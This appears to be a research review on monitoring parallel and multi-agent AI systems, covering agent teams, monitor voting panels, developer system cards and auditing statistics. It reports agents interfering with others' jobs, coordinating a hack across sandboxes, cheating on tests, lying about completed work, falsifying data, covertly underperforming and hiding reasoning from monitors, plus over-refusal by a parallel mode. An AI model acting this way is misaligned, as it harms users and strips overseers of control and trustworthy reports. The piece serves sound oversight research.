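The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and they overlap for both models. Their width suggests only about 50 test cases in most conditions, and perhaps 20 for the smaller stream model. The improvement for the larger model is borderline statistically significant, and even with it the monitor was wrong more than half the time.

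The difference was clearer on a second measure. In everyday situations involving some objective concern, such as a medical risk, the larger stream model raised the concern in its internal streams but not in its answer 44 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the original model. Su and colleagues count this as an improvement, since a monitor can recover a concern that the answer omits. But a model that told the user about every such concern would score zero, so a higher score isn't obviously better for the user. They also state that the stream models did better on all four measures, but one score fell slightly. The larger model noticed that it might be under observation, without saying so in its answer, 74 per cent of the time, down from 78 per cent.

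The comparison can't show that the streams themselves caused the gains. Su and colleagues trained the larger stream model on 3,864 conversations written by more capable models, including the text of the thinking streams, and compared it with the original model without that training. For their speed and security tests, they also trained an ordinary single-stream model on equivalent data, but the monitoring test had no such control. A single-stream model trained to write down the same concerns might have done just as well.

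## Experiments with agent teams and panels of monitors

The samples in the earlier sections are separate attempts at the same question. Agents in a team divide up the work, exchange messages and act before there is a final answer. Suppose the haulage firm replaces its 33 runs with a team in which one agent plans the loads, another books drivers and a third emails customers their delivery times. If the planner then finds a better plan and the system discards the old one, along with the trace behind it, the drivers still have their bookings and the customers still have the emails.

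*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured one such side effect. In one of its environments, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent, and the agents run jobs on a shared overnight budget too small for all of them. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank another agent's jobs without its agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. A language model judged whether the other agent had agreed, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than those of the same scenario without it, so a system that ran the team several times and kept the best result would probably favour runs with interference.

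### Separate runs with a shared channel

Runs that developers intend to keep separate can also end up working as a team. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board OpenAI had not approved. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board, although each ran in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

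In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recounts that some agents at OpenAI reasoned that they should continue because other agents were doing the same. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and they eventually set up another. It isn't clear how much these agents influenced each other, because an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. Anderson also describes instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 that used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs.

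The formulas for independent samples don't apply to runs like these, because a later run may read what an earlier run wrote outside its trace, even if that trace has been deleted. Before treating 33 runs as independent, an auditor has to check the storage and network the runs could reach, as well as their traces.

### No single log

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran teams of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same model. The manager split the task into eight parts and gave one to each coder. Each agent had its own context and couldn't see the others' reasoning or chat history, so information passed only through instructions, messages and files in a shared folder. No single log contained all the reasoning behind the finished program, so an overseer would have to piece it together from nine transcripts and the changes to the files.

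In the lorry team, the planner might write that it is leaving the weight check to whoever books the lorries, while the booking agent writes that the plan has presumably been checked. Each remark looks ordinary on its own, and only a monitor that reads both can detect that no agent checked the weight. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that interactions between agents increasingly shape how such systems behave, which makes human oversight harder.

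### How much worse teams did

Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams with single agents on tasks whose safety and business goals conflict. In one task, the agents build a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs \$4,000, discharging one costs \$500, and a missed case is fatal. The safety goal is to catch at least 95 per cent of the 28 sepsis cases, and the business goal is an average cost of at most \$1,000 per patient. That budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, so a program that stays within it must miss at least half of the cases.

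In another task, the program recommends 50 of 90 news articles. The list should contain at most 5 per cent misinformation and attract at least five million views, but the most popular articles are mostly misinformation. The safety target cannot be met even if views are ignored, because only 45 of the articles are genuine, so any list of 50 contains at least 10 per cent misinformation.

For the first task, the safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the second, it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower teams scored than single agents. A typical condition had roughly 30 runs.

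| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model on its own, or from a team's results on a different task. On a third set of tasks, teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical consulting proposals than a single agent did. The gap was less consistent for the newer models.

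These gaps are not rates of misconduct, because a team that keeps to the sepsis budget breaks no rule when it chooses one of two stated goals over the other. Srinivasan and colleagues also picked the two programming tasks because earlier work had found gaps there, so other tasks may well have smaller ones.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing sepsis patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. The model had to support each positive label with a quotation. It also had the outcome of the run in advance, which could have biased its labels, as having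 the answer biased the monitors of physics solutions.

They then tested how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. The gap fell to 18 points after adjusting for whether an agent had tested the program, to 17 after also adjusting for whether an agent had discovered the harm, and to 4 after also adjusting for whether one had tried to fix it. Together the three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the gap.

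That figure is probably too high. Most of the reduction comes from attempted fixes, and an attempt to catch more sepsis patients is closely tied to the score it is supposed to explain. The experimenters also observed these behaviours without controlling them, so they may not have caused the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16 per cent of the gap, and the result was not statistically significant.

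The discovery rates matter more for monitoring. In the standard team, at least one agent noticed the harm in an average of only 27 per cent of sepsis runs and 7 per cent of news runs. In the other runs, a monitor reading all nine transcripts would probably have found no remark about missed patients or misinformation, because no agent had looked for them. The monitor would have needed to test the program or notice that no agent had done so. Transcripts were more useful when an agent saw the harm and then ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Teams did all three more often than single agents.

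### Which remedies worked

The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the standard team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
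|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead worked mainly by getting agents to test and fix the program. The document did not increase testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it instead made the agents more cautious. On the news task, the lead alone had no detectable effect. The group chat's gain on sepsis was also too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

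Code review did not reliably close the gap. The experimenters tried a separate reviewer for each coder, peer review among the coders, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either. A provider that assigns a separate monitor to each trace might have the same problem, since no monitor would be responsible for the combined result.

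### Information that arrives too late

All the agents in those teams worked for the same user. Paliskara and colleagues studied teams in which each agent worked for a different person, and compared them with a single coordinator that worked for everyone. On the shared computing budget, Opus 5 teams achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result and their coordinator 64 per cent. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. Agents in larger teams also left more of the work to others. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

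Teams often had the necessary information, but the agent that made the decision did not use it. In another environment, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one person had a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. In 94 to 99 per cent of the episodes that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent a message about the request, but the message was in its context at the time in only 47 to 67 per cent. An overseer reading the full log afterwards would find the request and might wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

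Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in unchanged reruns. For Sonnet 5, the rule raised the figure from 30 to 62 per cent.

### Warnings inside a team

Vaid recounts that Paglieri and colleagues (2026) observed agents that reported another agent's cheating to the rest of the group but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading. Whether a report goes further depends on how the system handles it, and Vaid's own experiments suggest how selection could hide such reports.

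Each programming problem in those experiments had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and explain that the test was wrong. The software accepted only code that passed the visible tests, so it rejected both honest responses and accepted code that passed by cheating.

Best-of-N with those tests as the scorer would return a cheat whenever the batch contained one, although Vaid did not select a final answer. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. If that rate applied to every problem, 91 per cent of batches of 33 would contain a cheat, and in each of those batches any trace that reported the faulty test would be discarded. This is an inference from Vaid's figures, but the only explicit warnings could realistically be discarded this way.

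Warnings influenced other agents if they came early enough. When the shared record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated, and a warning in the team chat reduced this to 18. In another experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the record already labelled the cheat as accepted. When the record contained an accepted cheat, a note beside an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

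Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the shared record, and of the 172 agents that then saw it, 59 cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help. An auditor would still need a copy, which the system could store where other agents can't read it.

The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave similarly impossible tasks to teams of three agents that shared a message board. Some teams had three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, while mixed teams had one copy each of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

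The all-Sol teams identified the conflict between the task and its tests in 14 of 21 episodes, but never escalated it to a human. Their only escalations, all in one episode, were about a malfunctioning tool. An overseer who saw only the final code would not have learned what these teams had found. The mixed teams identified the conflict in 19 of 21 episodes and escalated 23 times. With so few episodes, the difference in how often the teams identified the conflict could easily be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least this large about 13 per cent of the time. The difference in escalations is less likely to be due to chance.

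The instructions affected escalation too. Mixed teams with the same tools escalated 15 times in seven episodes under Zhang's own prompt, but once in seven episodes under a prompt that told agents to stop if they found a flawed test. Developers who want to hear about such problems should probably tell agents to report them as well as to stop.

In the Hugging Face incident, one agent judged another's uploads to be malicious and decided not to take part. But in August 2026, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

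### Votes among monitors

An overseer can also have several monitors judge the same item and go with the majority. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested this with six open-weight models from five families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models labelled items from six datasets as safe or unsafe. The items were prompts, responses, dialogue and descriptions of actions, not reasoning traces. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models labelled it unsafe.

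Each model judged an item alone and then again after reading a message from six simulated peers. All six peers gave the wrong label in the main condition and abstained in the control condition, which separates the effect of the wrong label from the effect of being asked again. The peers' messages were scripted, not written by the other models on the panel.

Hu and Qu also predicted how often the panel would raise a false alarm if its members' errors were independent. The calculation works like the earlier binomial sum for majority voting, except that each model has its own false alarm rate. The table compares this prediction with how often the panel actually flagged harmless items.

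| Condition | Average model | Panel, predicted if independent | Panel, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 8.6% | 21.6% |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Peers give the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

After the wrong message, the panel flagged every harmless item in all six datasets, including a question about how to gut a fish. The panel did worse than its average member because majority voting amplifies errors that most members make, as it does in votes on answers. If four of the six models always raise a false alarm, the panel always does too.

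The wrong message raised each model's error rate before the vote. The prediction was then almost exactly right, so those higher rates were enough to explain the panel's failure without any correlation between the models' errors. When the models judged alone, the panel did much worse than predicted because the models tended to find the same items difficult. Using different model families evidently did not make their errors independent.

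Misses changed much less. The average model missed 8.2 per cent of harmful items when its peers abstained and 22.1 per cent after they had wrongly called the items safe, but the panel's miss rate rose only from 6.3 to 7.7 per cent. When a message contradicted their earlier judgement, the models changed from safe to unsafe 75.3 per cent of the time and from unsafe to safe only 16.8 per cent of the time. The last two percentages come from different mixtures of models and items, so they are not directly comparable.

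A panel that flags everything hardly ever misses harm, but its flags don't distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. Even the abstaining peers raised the panel's false alarm rate from 21.6 to 43.0 per cent. Telling the models to think independently did not reliably undo the effect. In the one model with enough cases to test, it restored 44 per cent of the changed judgements.

Newer models were not consistently more resistant. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, the wrong message changed 8 to 20 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's correct judgements on harmless items, depending on the dataset, and 12 to 58 per cent of the later GPT-5.4-mini's. The experiment does not show how a panel of leading models would behave in a live discussion, but a provider can avoid the problem fairly easily by recording each monitor's judgement before it sees the others' opinions.

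### Sharing evidence instead of verdicts

Monitors that never communicate can't build on each other's findings, which is a disadvantage when a flaw is hard to find. If ten investigators work separately and each has a 20 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, a majority will find it less than 1 per cent of the time, but at least one will find it 89 per cent of the time. An agent that collects their findings and checks each one could therefore catch many flaws that a majority vote would miss, provided it can tell a real finding from a mistaken one.

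In Zhang's teams, one agent typically posted a diagnosis that pointed to specific lines of code, and the others inspected those lines before agreeing. Zhang thinks the mixed teams did better because their members contributed different things, not because a majority was more often right. The peers in Hu and Qu's experiment gave only a label, with no evidence for the models to check. This may partly explain why communication helped in Zhang's experiment and did harm in Hu and Qu's, although the models and tasks were also very different. If monitors share their work, it is probably safer to pass on the suspicious passage from the trace without the verdict, so that each monitor can check the passage instead of following a majority.

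## What developers of deployed systems test, record and disclose

Most of the experiments described so far used systems that researchers set up themselves. Public evidence about commercial products comes mainly from system cards, which are reports that developers publish with a new model to describe how they tested it and which safeguards they added. OpenAI's cards are useful here because the company sells parallel sampling as a setting called Pro and has explained when it tests Pro separately.

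### How OpenAI tests Pro

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 Pro as the ordinary GPT-5 reasoning model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". OpenAI judged that the ordinary model's safety results were "strong proxies" for Pro's, so it did not rerun those evaluations in the parallel setting.

When OpenAI later released GPT-5.4 Pro, the accompanying system card covered only the ordinary version, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Critics objected that a system card should describe the system people use, and that a system that draws many samples can do more than one that draws a single sample.

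OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, keeps the default but adds an exception. OpenAI now tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. The separate results are as follows:

- On a 60-question test of practical know-how relevant to biological threats, Pro scored 81.67 per cent, which is one question more than the expert baseline of 80 per cent. The ordinary model scored below the baseline, leaving refusals aside.
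- On biochemistry questions, Pro scored 39.26 per cent and the ordinary model 32.32 per cent.
- On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, both did slightly better than earlier models.

OpenAI skipped a set of hacking challenges for Pro because the ordinary model already solved nearly all of them. It had also decided in advance that a 30 per cent increase in the biochemistry score over GPT-5.4 Thinking would call for further investigation. OpenAI measures this increase in points, and Pro scored 8.29 points higher, which is 27 per cent above GPT-5.4 Thinking's score.

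All of these tests measure capability. The card's alignment results, which cover whether the model deceives people or oversteps its instructions, are for the ordinary model. In September, The Next Web (2026) reported that paying users would also get a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not appear to discuss that version.

### How far the proxy holds

OpenAI's figures on capability support the critics. The ordinary model's biochemistry score underestimated Pro's by seven points, and the two versions scored on opposite sides of the expert baseline on the biological know-how test.

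The argument for the proxy is stronger for misbehaviour. If each run inside Pro gets the same prompt, tools and reasoning effort as an ordinary run, it should misbehave at the same rate. If Pro then returns one of its samples unchanged, the earlier bound of $Np$ applies. OpenAI resampled internal coding work and found that 0.01 per cent of GPT-5.5's responses reached severity 3, the second-highest level on its scale of misbehaviour. With 33 runs, even a selector that always preferred such responses would return one at most 0.33 per cent of the time.

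The bound is much less reassuring for common misbehaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29 per cent of samples. If a parallel setting made eight independent attempts at that task, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one contained the lie, and what the user saw would depend on which attempt the selector chose.

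| Selector choosing among eight attempts | Chance that it returns the lie |
|---|---|
| Indifferent to lying | 29% |
| Prefers answers that report success | 94% |
| Recognises false reports and avoids them | about 0.005% |

The ordinary model's 29 per cent is a good proxy only if the selector is indifferent to whether an answer reports success. A selector that favours reports of success is quite plausible, because the honest answer is an admission of failure. OpenAI's brief description of Pro in these cards omits the number of runs and the rule for combining them, so outsiders can't tell which row applies. If Pro synthesises a new answer instead of selecting an existing one, even the bound doesn't hold.

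Systems built on the same model can behave differently. In simulated workplace tests that OpenAI designed to be difficult, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions, 18.8 per cent of the time. When OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0 per cent.

OpenAI explains in *GPT 5 6 August Updates* that it runs safety evaluations, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most usage happens there. It runs capability evaluations at maximum effort to find an upper limit. Safety results from the lowest settings are a sensible estimate of what most users experience, but applying them to a parallel setting would mean extrapolating from the setting that uses the least compute to one of the settings that use the most.

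In its preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted performance across levels of reasoning effort instead of reporting a single score. Plotting misbehaviour against the number of parallel runs would test the proxy directly.

### Other parallel and multi-agent products

Google tested its parallel mode, Deep Think, separately from the ordinary model. When it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, it reported that the mode did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on content safety but was more likely to refuse harmless requests. This is some evidence that safety results don't always carry over from an ordinary model to its parallel mode. However, Google had also trained the model to use its parallel reasoning, so sampling alone may not explain the difference.

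OpenAI has also tested systems with several agents, though more thoroughly for capability than for misbehaviour. Its security experts ran GPT-6 Astra at the Ultra reasoning setting, which let the main agent use up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety but gave no technical help. Within 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and combined them into a working attack. The browser build lacked some of the usual protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

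The card also reports how often Astra tries to contact other agents without permission. None of those measurements covers agents working for the same user within Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, even though OpenAI had noticed such agents communicating during internal testing. A product with 64 subagents would presumably give them many opportunities to communicate.

OpenAI went further with dots, always-on personal agents that run on Astra and often delegate work to subagents. It repeated several alignment tests in the software that dots use, although the model was unchanged. On a difficult set of workplace tasks, the rate of severe misbehaviour was 0.84 per cent, slightly lower than in Codex. Most other results were also similar, which supports the proxy.

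A new test found a problem that depended on how people use the product. It gave dots a sequence of related tasks in which the limits on what they could do often changed without being explicitly announced. Moderate violations of those limits appeared in 8.6 per cent of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent when there were ten. A test with one task per session could not have found this, however well it measured the underlying model.

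### What the monitors cover

OpenAI monitors Astra for misalignment by reading the model's reasoning together with its actions and tool-call results. Inside the company, this monitoring covers all work in which Astra uses tools, including training runs and evaluations. The first layer is meant to miss as little as possible, and a later layer assigns each issue a priority. Issues with the highest priority, P0, trigger a page to the security team.

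With Astra's release, OpenAI extended a similar system to customers, with differences between interfaces.

| Where Astra runs | Coverage OpenAI describes |
|---|---|
| Inside OpenAI, with tools | All use monitored; staff can stop the work |
| Codex, ChatGPT and most use of the Responses API (a developer interface), with tools | Monitored; the system can pause or end a conversation |
| Responses API requests with no persistent link between them | Monitored, with alerts, but the system cannot join them into one trajectory or pause them automatically |
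| Chat Completions API (an older developer interface) | Not monitored for misalignment, because the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time |

The monitor works alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges.

None of these documents appears to state whether OpenAI records the traces that a parallel setting discards, or whether a monitor reviews them. The phrase "all tool-using inference" could include discarded runs that used tools, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether such a run counts as part of the trajectory that the monitor reviews.

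The monitoring that OpenAI describes does not cover runs without tools. If 33 runs worked out the lorry question by reasoning alone, OpenAI's description does not commit it to checking any of them for misalignment. A separate system scans all conversations, but only for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, so it isn't designed to flag a model that copied last week's lorry total.

Even if a monitor reads a trace, a person may never see it. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says its staff mainly reviewed transcripts that the monitor had rated severity 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled severity 3, the monitor gave that rating or higher 97.6 per cent of the time. To estimate how the monitor would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI removed each category's description from its instructions, one at a time. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severity 3 cases at 3 or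 higher, though it still rated 95 per cent at least 2. A new kind of misbehaviour could therefore be rated 2 and not reach a reviewer, and OpenAI was developing further stages to catch such cases.

The computation required may also limit how much developers monitor. According to The Next Web, safety monitoring adds 20 per cent to OpenAI's computation. If the same proportion applied to parallel sampling, monitoring 33 runs would take about as much computation as six or seven more runs.

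### Who outside the developer can read traces

As with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's customers can get summaries of Astra's reasoning but not the raw text. Business customers can also receive alerts when the monitor suspects misalignment. In some products, when a conversation is paused, users can review an explanation and a list of the agent's actions before deciding whether to continue. Explanations are not always available, partly because OpenAI has promised some customers not to retain their data. That promise could also prevent anyone from reviewing a discarded trace later.

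Selected evaluators get more access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and could see its reasoning for two of them. It could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also examined Astra's raw reasoning. In simulated hacking exercises, AISI saw from this reasoning that the model sometimes asked for permission, recognised that the reply was automated, and went ahead without any person's approval.

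AISI also found that the interface available to ordinary users often failed to return summaries. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent were missing. AISI had planned to use summaries to monitor its own cyber evaluations, and warned that gaps this large could undermine the method. When a model reasons in parallel, a user who receives one summary also may not know which run it describes, or whether it describes the step that combined the runs.

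The published accounts of Apollo's and AISI's access don't mention discarded parallel traces. An evaluator can get similar traces by running the ordinary model many times. Reading all of them is a good way to estimate $p$ but doesn't test the rule that selects or combines the answers.

### How published scores count repeated runs

Developers often run a model several times on each test question and report a single percentage. The rule for combining the runs can hide rare results or make them prominent. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single run. Consensus@32 counts a question as correct if the most common answer among 32 runs is correct. Pass@12 counts it as correct if any of 12 runs succeeds.

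The table shows the expected score on one question under each rule, assuming the runs are independent. The consensus score also assumes that all unsuccessful runs give the same wrong answer and that a tie counts as a failure.

| Chance that one run succeeds | Pass@1 | Consensus@32 | Pass@12 | Any success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | about 0% | 11% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | about 0% | 46% | 56% |
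| 60% | 60% | 84% | about 100% | about 100% |

OpenAI used consensus@32 to test GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, on the biological know-how questions. The model scored 79.2 per cent, just under the 80 per cent threshold that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability. A question earns no credit under consensus if ten runs are right and the other 22 agree on a wrong answer, but a skilled user who asked 32 times might still recognise the right answer. The score therefore doesn't measure how much the model could help someone who asks repeatedly.

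How developers score refusals can matter even more. On the same questions, Astra scored 63.33 per cent, but 90 per cent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. OpenAI has treated these models as highly capable in biology anyway, so the narrow miss did not change its safeguards.

For professional hacking challenges, OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 16 times on each and reported pass@12. The usual way to calculate this averages over every possible choice of 12 runs from the 16. With $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeed, the score is

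$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

One success in 16 runs earns 75 per cent of the credit for a challenge, and two earn 95 per cent. OpenAI says it recorded the measure over "the best set of rollouts", which could also mean that it picked the 12 most successful runs. In that case, one success would earn full credit.

Its simulated network attacks used a simpler rule, under which a model passed a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios. GPT-5.4 Thinking failed one that the older GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. This may have been luck, since a model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts would pass a scenario 56 per cent of the time. The published results give only pass or fail, so readers can't tell whether a model succeeded once or 16 times.

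The choice of scoring rule can also change which model ranks first. On AISI's hardest short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 score of any model AISI had tested (90.5 per cent) but the second-highest pass@1 score (66.7 per cent). Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense when an attacker can keep trying. For CVE-Bench, OpenAI used pass@1 because an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect.

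Consensus would be nearly useless for measuring misbehaviour, because almost every rare problem would score zero. Developers and evaluators mostly report the share of individual runs that misbehave, which works well if there are enough runs. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. At Astra's rate, at least one of 33 parallel runs would falsify labels about 5.5 per cent of the time.

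OpenAI's largest test of misbehaviour used 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding work. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last request, generated one new response from each model and had a monitor rate each response. Astra received 34 ratings of severity 3 or higher (0.063 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. One response per task gives a good estimate of the average rate on that kind of work, but it can't show whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few tasks. That distribution determines how much of the misbehaviour a vote among parallel samples would filter out.

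### Traces are becoming less informative

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was less able than earlier models to control what it wrote in its reasoning, and took this as a reason for more confidence in monitoring. Astra, five months later, had more control than earlier models. In traces of roughly 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to fill its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk, and it did so while correctly answering an unrelated history question.

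Astra's traces also revealed less in OpenAI's standard tests, which do not tell the model to evade monitoring. A monitor that read only the reasoning was worse at detecting hidden influences and misbehaviour than it had been with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often left them almost empty. In some health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. OpenAI says its concerns are largely based on other tests, in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

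AISI's findings are consistent with this. It estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also found Astra's reasoning more compressed and sometimes unclear, but did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

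OpenAI tested monitoring on Astra, and the results depended heavily on what the monitor could see. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less, and some successful attacks came with no reasoning at all, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. A provider that stored only the reasoning text of its discarded runs would lose the record of actions that helped the monitor in this test.

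Access to a model's actions helped monitors less in detecting deliberate underperformance, which can look like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly and to avoid detection, a monitor that checked the reasoning for this caught fewer than 11 per cent of the affected answers, but it caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which had access to the full trajectory, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. It said it released Astra despite the decline because it had found that the model broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

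Astra's ability to hide its activity still has limits. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while programming, and chose problems it could solve only by writing out its reasoning. A monitor with full access detected this every time. In another test, Astra had to break out of a restricted environment without being noticed. It evaded the reasoning monitor less often at higher reasoning effort, apparently because writing more gave it more chances to mention what it was doing. Reading more parallel traces might help in the same way, but only if the model writes something in them.

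## How many traces an auditor should read, and which

An auditor may want to estimate how often a model misbehaves, or to find the particular answers that misbehaviour affected. A modest random sample of traces is enough to estimate the rate, provided the behaviour isn't too rare. Finding the affected answers takes far more reading, and the result depends heavily on false alarms and on which traces the auditor picks.

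### What a clean sample shows

As before, $n$ independent traces contain no misbehaviour with probability $(1-p)^n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, sets this expression equal to 5 per cent to find an upper limit for the rate of a side effect that no patient had:

$$p_u = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were above $p_u$, a sample this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and it works because $-\ln 0.05$ is close to 3. The result is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

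An auditor who reads all 33 traces behind one lorry answer and finds nothing wrong can rule out only problem rates above 8.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 3,000 clean traces, the limit is 0.1 per cent. An auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour at least once needs to read $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.999$ traces, which rounds up to 2,995.

These figures assume the monitor never misses a case. If it catches a share $s$ of misbehaving traces, $sp$ replaces $p$ in the formulas. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) give two realistic values for $s$ in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable OpenAI model during training, after that model had learned two tricks for passing coding tests without doing the work. The monitor caught 95 per cent of these cases when it could read the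 reasoning as well as the actions, and 60 per cent when it could read only the actions and outputs.

| True rate | Traces needed, perfect monitor | Monitor catches 95% | Monitor catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 314 | 498 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,152 | 4,992 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 31,500 | about 49,900 |

A good monitor's misses therefore add little to the number of traces an auditor needs. But the 95 per cent figure comes from two tricks so crude that a text search could find them afterwards. OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught deliberate underperformance in GPT-6 Astra less than 11 per cent of the time. At that rate, an auditor would need more than 27,000 traces to have the same chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour, and no sample would be large enough if the monitor never recognised the behaviour.

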